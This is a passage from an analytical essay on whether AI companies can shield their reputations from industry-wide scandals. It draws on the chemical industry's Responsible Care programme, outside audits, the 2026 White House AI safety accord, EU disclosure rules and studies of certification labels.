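Wang and Laufer advise a company to distance itself from another firm's AI crisis by explaining how its own technology or practices differ, but they did not test this advice. In the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, information about differences between algorithms stopped people from generalising, but it did not come from a company defending itself.

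A company can also try to set itself apart before there is a crisis. Anthropic has based much of its public identity on putting safety first, Fortune (2026) reports. After it objected to terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the US Department of War labelled it a "supply chain risk", which restricts the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. Giving up business is better evidence of sincerity than a slogan, because an insincere company would have had a strong reason to give in. But this evidence concerns those two uses of AI, and it tells us little about how safe the models are.

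On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised it. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and some people who want AI built as fast as possible, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The Center accuses Anthropic of warning the public about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. It also says the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

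Anthropic says it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about AI's risks. It said this before the statement appeared, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The Center's complaint about pausing concerns that policy.

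Anthropic could have stronger safeguards than its rivals and still be unsafe, if the whole industry is unsafe. The statement says that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but it singles Anthropic out as the only one that portrays itself as an AI safety company. Some signatories work for other AI companies and may gain from the criticism, but others don't. Whether or not the criticism is fair, Anthropic's claim to be responsible exposed it to an attack that its rivals escaped.

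Critics also disagree with Anthropic about what "safe" means. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. According to Fortune, the company apologised in June 2026 for initially obscuring when safeguards were affecting its model Fable 5, which had annoyed AI researchers.

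Most of the public may not follow any of this. Few American adults use Claude, so most cannot compare Anthropic's reputation with their own experience. GlobeScan's survey suggests that people distinguish AI companies from technology companies, but according to Trellis it covered whole sectors, so it cannot show whether people distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI. Better evidence would come from asking the same people about several named developers before and after one of them had a scandal.

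In chemical industry polls cited by King and Lenox (2000) in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole. Regular chatbot users may similarly distinguish individual AI companies from the industry, since they know one company's product well.

A company that convinces the public it is more careful than its competitors protects itself but doesn't repair the reputation of AI. Its success could also make a later failure more damaging. If the developer people consider the most careful hides a serious incident, they can reasonably suspect that the others are worse.

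### What the chemical industry's programme achieved

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the chemical industry was already worsening. King and Lenox report that the share with an unfavourable view rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990, while the favourable share fell from 30% to 14%.

The main American chemical trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that all its members had to adopt. The codes contain more than 100 management practices covering pollution, safety, transport and relations with people who live near plants. Members held thousands of plant tours, and the association improved its system for helping after an accident.

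Barnett and King tested whether the programme reduced reputation spillover. For 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, they measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days, compared with the movement predicted from the wider market. The table gives their estimates of an average accident's effect on companies with a plant in the same branch of the industry.

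| Period | Fall in other companies' share prices |
| --- | --- |
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care | negligible |

The programme appears to have worked by limiting the harm that members' own accidents did to everyone else. Members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. A company could therefore get much of the benefit without joining, which makes it surprising that so many joined. King and Lenox found that larger, better-known companies and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to join. Like the company with 20% of the AI business, they had the most to lose from a bad industry reputation.

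These estimates are less certain than the table suggests. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the rise after the disaster is based on a comparison with very few accidents. Barnett and King checked whether spillover had faded simply because Bhopal was further in the past and found no clear sign of this, but something else could have changed around 1990. Share prices also measure investors' expectations, and investors may have calmed down when the public had not.

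### A shelter for poor performers?

King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme with those of other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, though members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more fully. From 1990 to 1996, members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly.

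The programme had no effective penalties. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes. King and Lenox warn that such a programme can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to identify and put pressure on careless companies when careful ones display the same badge. A trade association can also protect its members by "working to influence perception rather than the problem itself".

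The two studies are compatible. A plant can pollute steadily for years without an accident, and people who live nearby may be less alarmed by an accident if they already understand the risks. Their calmer reaction and their trust in the industry were justified if the tours and meetings gave them accurate information, but not if they heard only reassurance.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run to improve safety. The institute had few members and the backing of a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and the regulator then carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a company and have the power to punish it.

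A similar arrangement might work for the developers of the most powerful AI models, because there are so few of them. It would be much harder to organise the many companies that use AI to write articles, answer customers or screen job applications. Those companies have less in common than chemical manufacturers, and most would not think of themselves as part of an AI industry.

### Outside auditors

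From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain certification from an independent body, which should have made it harder for poor performers to hide. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear average effect on emissions (*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no clear effect on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

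The certificates may have made a difference too small for these studies to detect. Another possible explanation is that the original codes required certain procedures but did not limit pollution. An auditor who checks only procedures can approve a heavily polluting plant if its paperwork is in order. The AI equivalent would be to confirm that a developer has a safety team without testing what its models do.

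On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

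In December the White House set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the six companies to hire outside auditors, with standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The accord's effectiveness depends largely on who chooses the auditors and whether they publish their findings. An auditor that relies on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient, and one that reports only to the board gives the public nothing to judge. Because the accord is voluntary, it carries no legal penalty of its own for a company that fails an audit.

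Good auditors might still prevent some scandals. If an auditor had been reviewing the activity of OpenAI's agents in June, it might have noticed the Medicare breach before the company did in August. But an auditor of AI developers would not have checked the *Sun-Times* reading list or Deloitte's citations, because those failures happened at companies using AI. A safety audit also would not resolve objections to a company replacing its staff with AI, because the AI may work perfectly well.

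### Disclosure rules and penalties

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers deployers as well as developers. Developers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, sound, images and video so that software can detect it, though lawmakers gave those with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

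The exception for reviewed text gives publishers a reason to have a person check AI work, since a checked article does not need a label that might put readers off. It could also tempt them to count a quick glance as a review. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowers trust even when disclosure is compulsory, so honest companies may still lose some trust under the law.

Fines can make concealment less attractive. Without a fine, a company can expect to lose less by hiding its use of AI than by admitting it if the chance of exposure is below *a* / *e*, where *a* is the loss from admission and *e* is the loss from exposure. A fine of *f* lowers that threshold to *a* / (*e* + *f*), so a fine that doubles the loss from exposure halves the threshold.

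The same reasoning applies to carelessness. The company with 5% of the AI business gained $1 million by not checking its output, so its expected fine must exceed $1 million to change its decision. If regulators catch one careless company in ten, the fine for each company caught must exceed $10 million. Under the AI Act, a large company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Delphia and Global Predictions paid far less for AI washing in the United States, but both were small firms.

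### Raising trust and deserving it

Certification can raise trust in AI, at least in surveys. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially for high-stakes decisions. They eased worries about personal data more than worries about how well a system performed.

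Outside standards also raised companies' grades in the experiment by Prissé and colleagues in Singapore, but full transparency raised them about three times as much. A company that publishes how its AI works may therefore gain more trust than one that only displays a certificate, though both results are based on descriptions of companies rather than real ones.

Participants in such studies have to take the certificate or standard at face value, so a worthless label with the same design would presumably have reassured them just as much. Human oversight can also reassure people without protecting them. People expected fewer errors when a person made the final decision, but that person protects them only if given enough time to examine the AI's work and enough authority to overrule it.

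To find out whether an audit makes AI more trustworthy, researchers would have to measure conduct, such as how often a chatbot gives wrong answers or how quickly a company reports incidents. They could then compare audited companies with similar unaudited ones, as the studies of Responsible Care did. If they also measured public trust, they could tell whether people were responding to better conduct or only to the certificate.

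Barnett and King explain that a certificate can help people tell companies apart only if poor performers find it too hard or too expensive to get. If all six signatories of the White House accord pass their audits, the public will learn little about which to trust unless the auditors also publish how each one performed.
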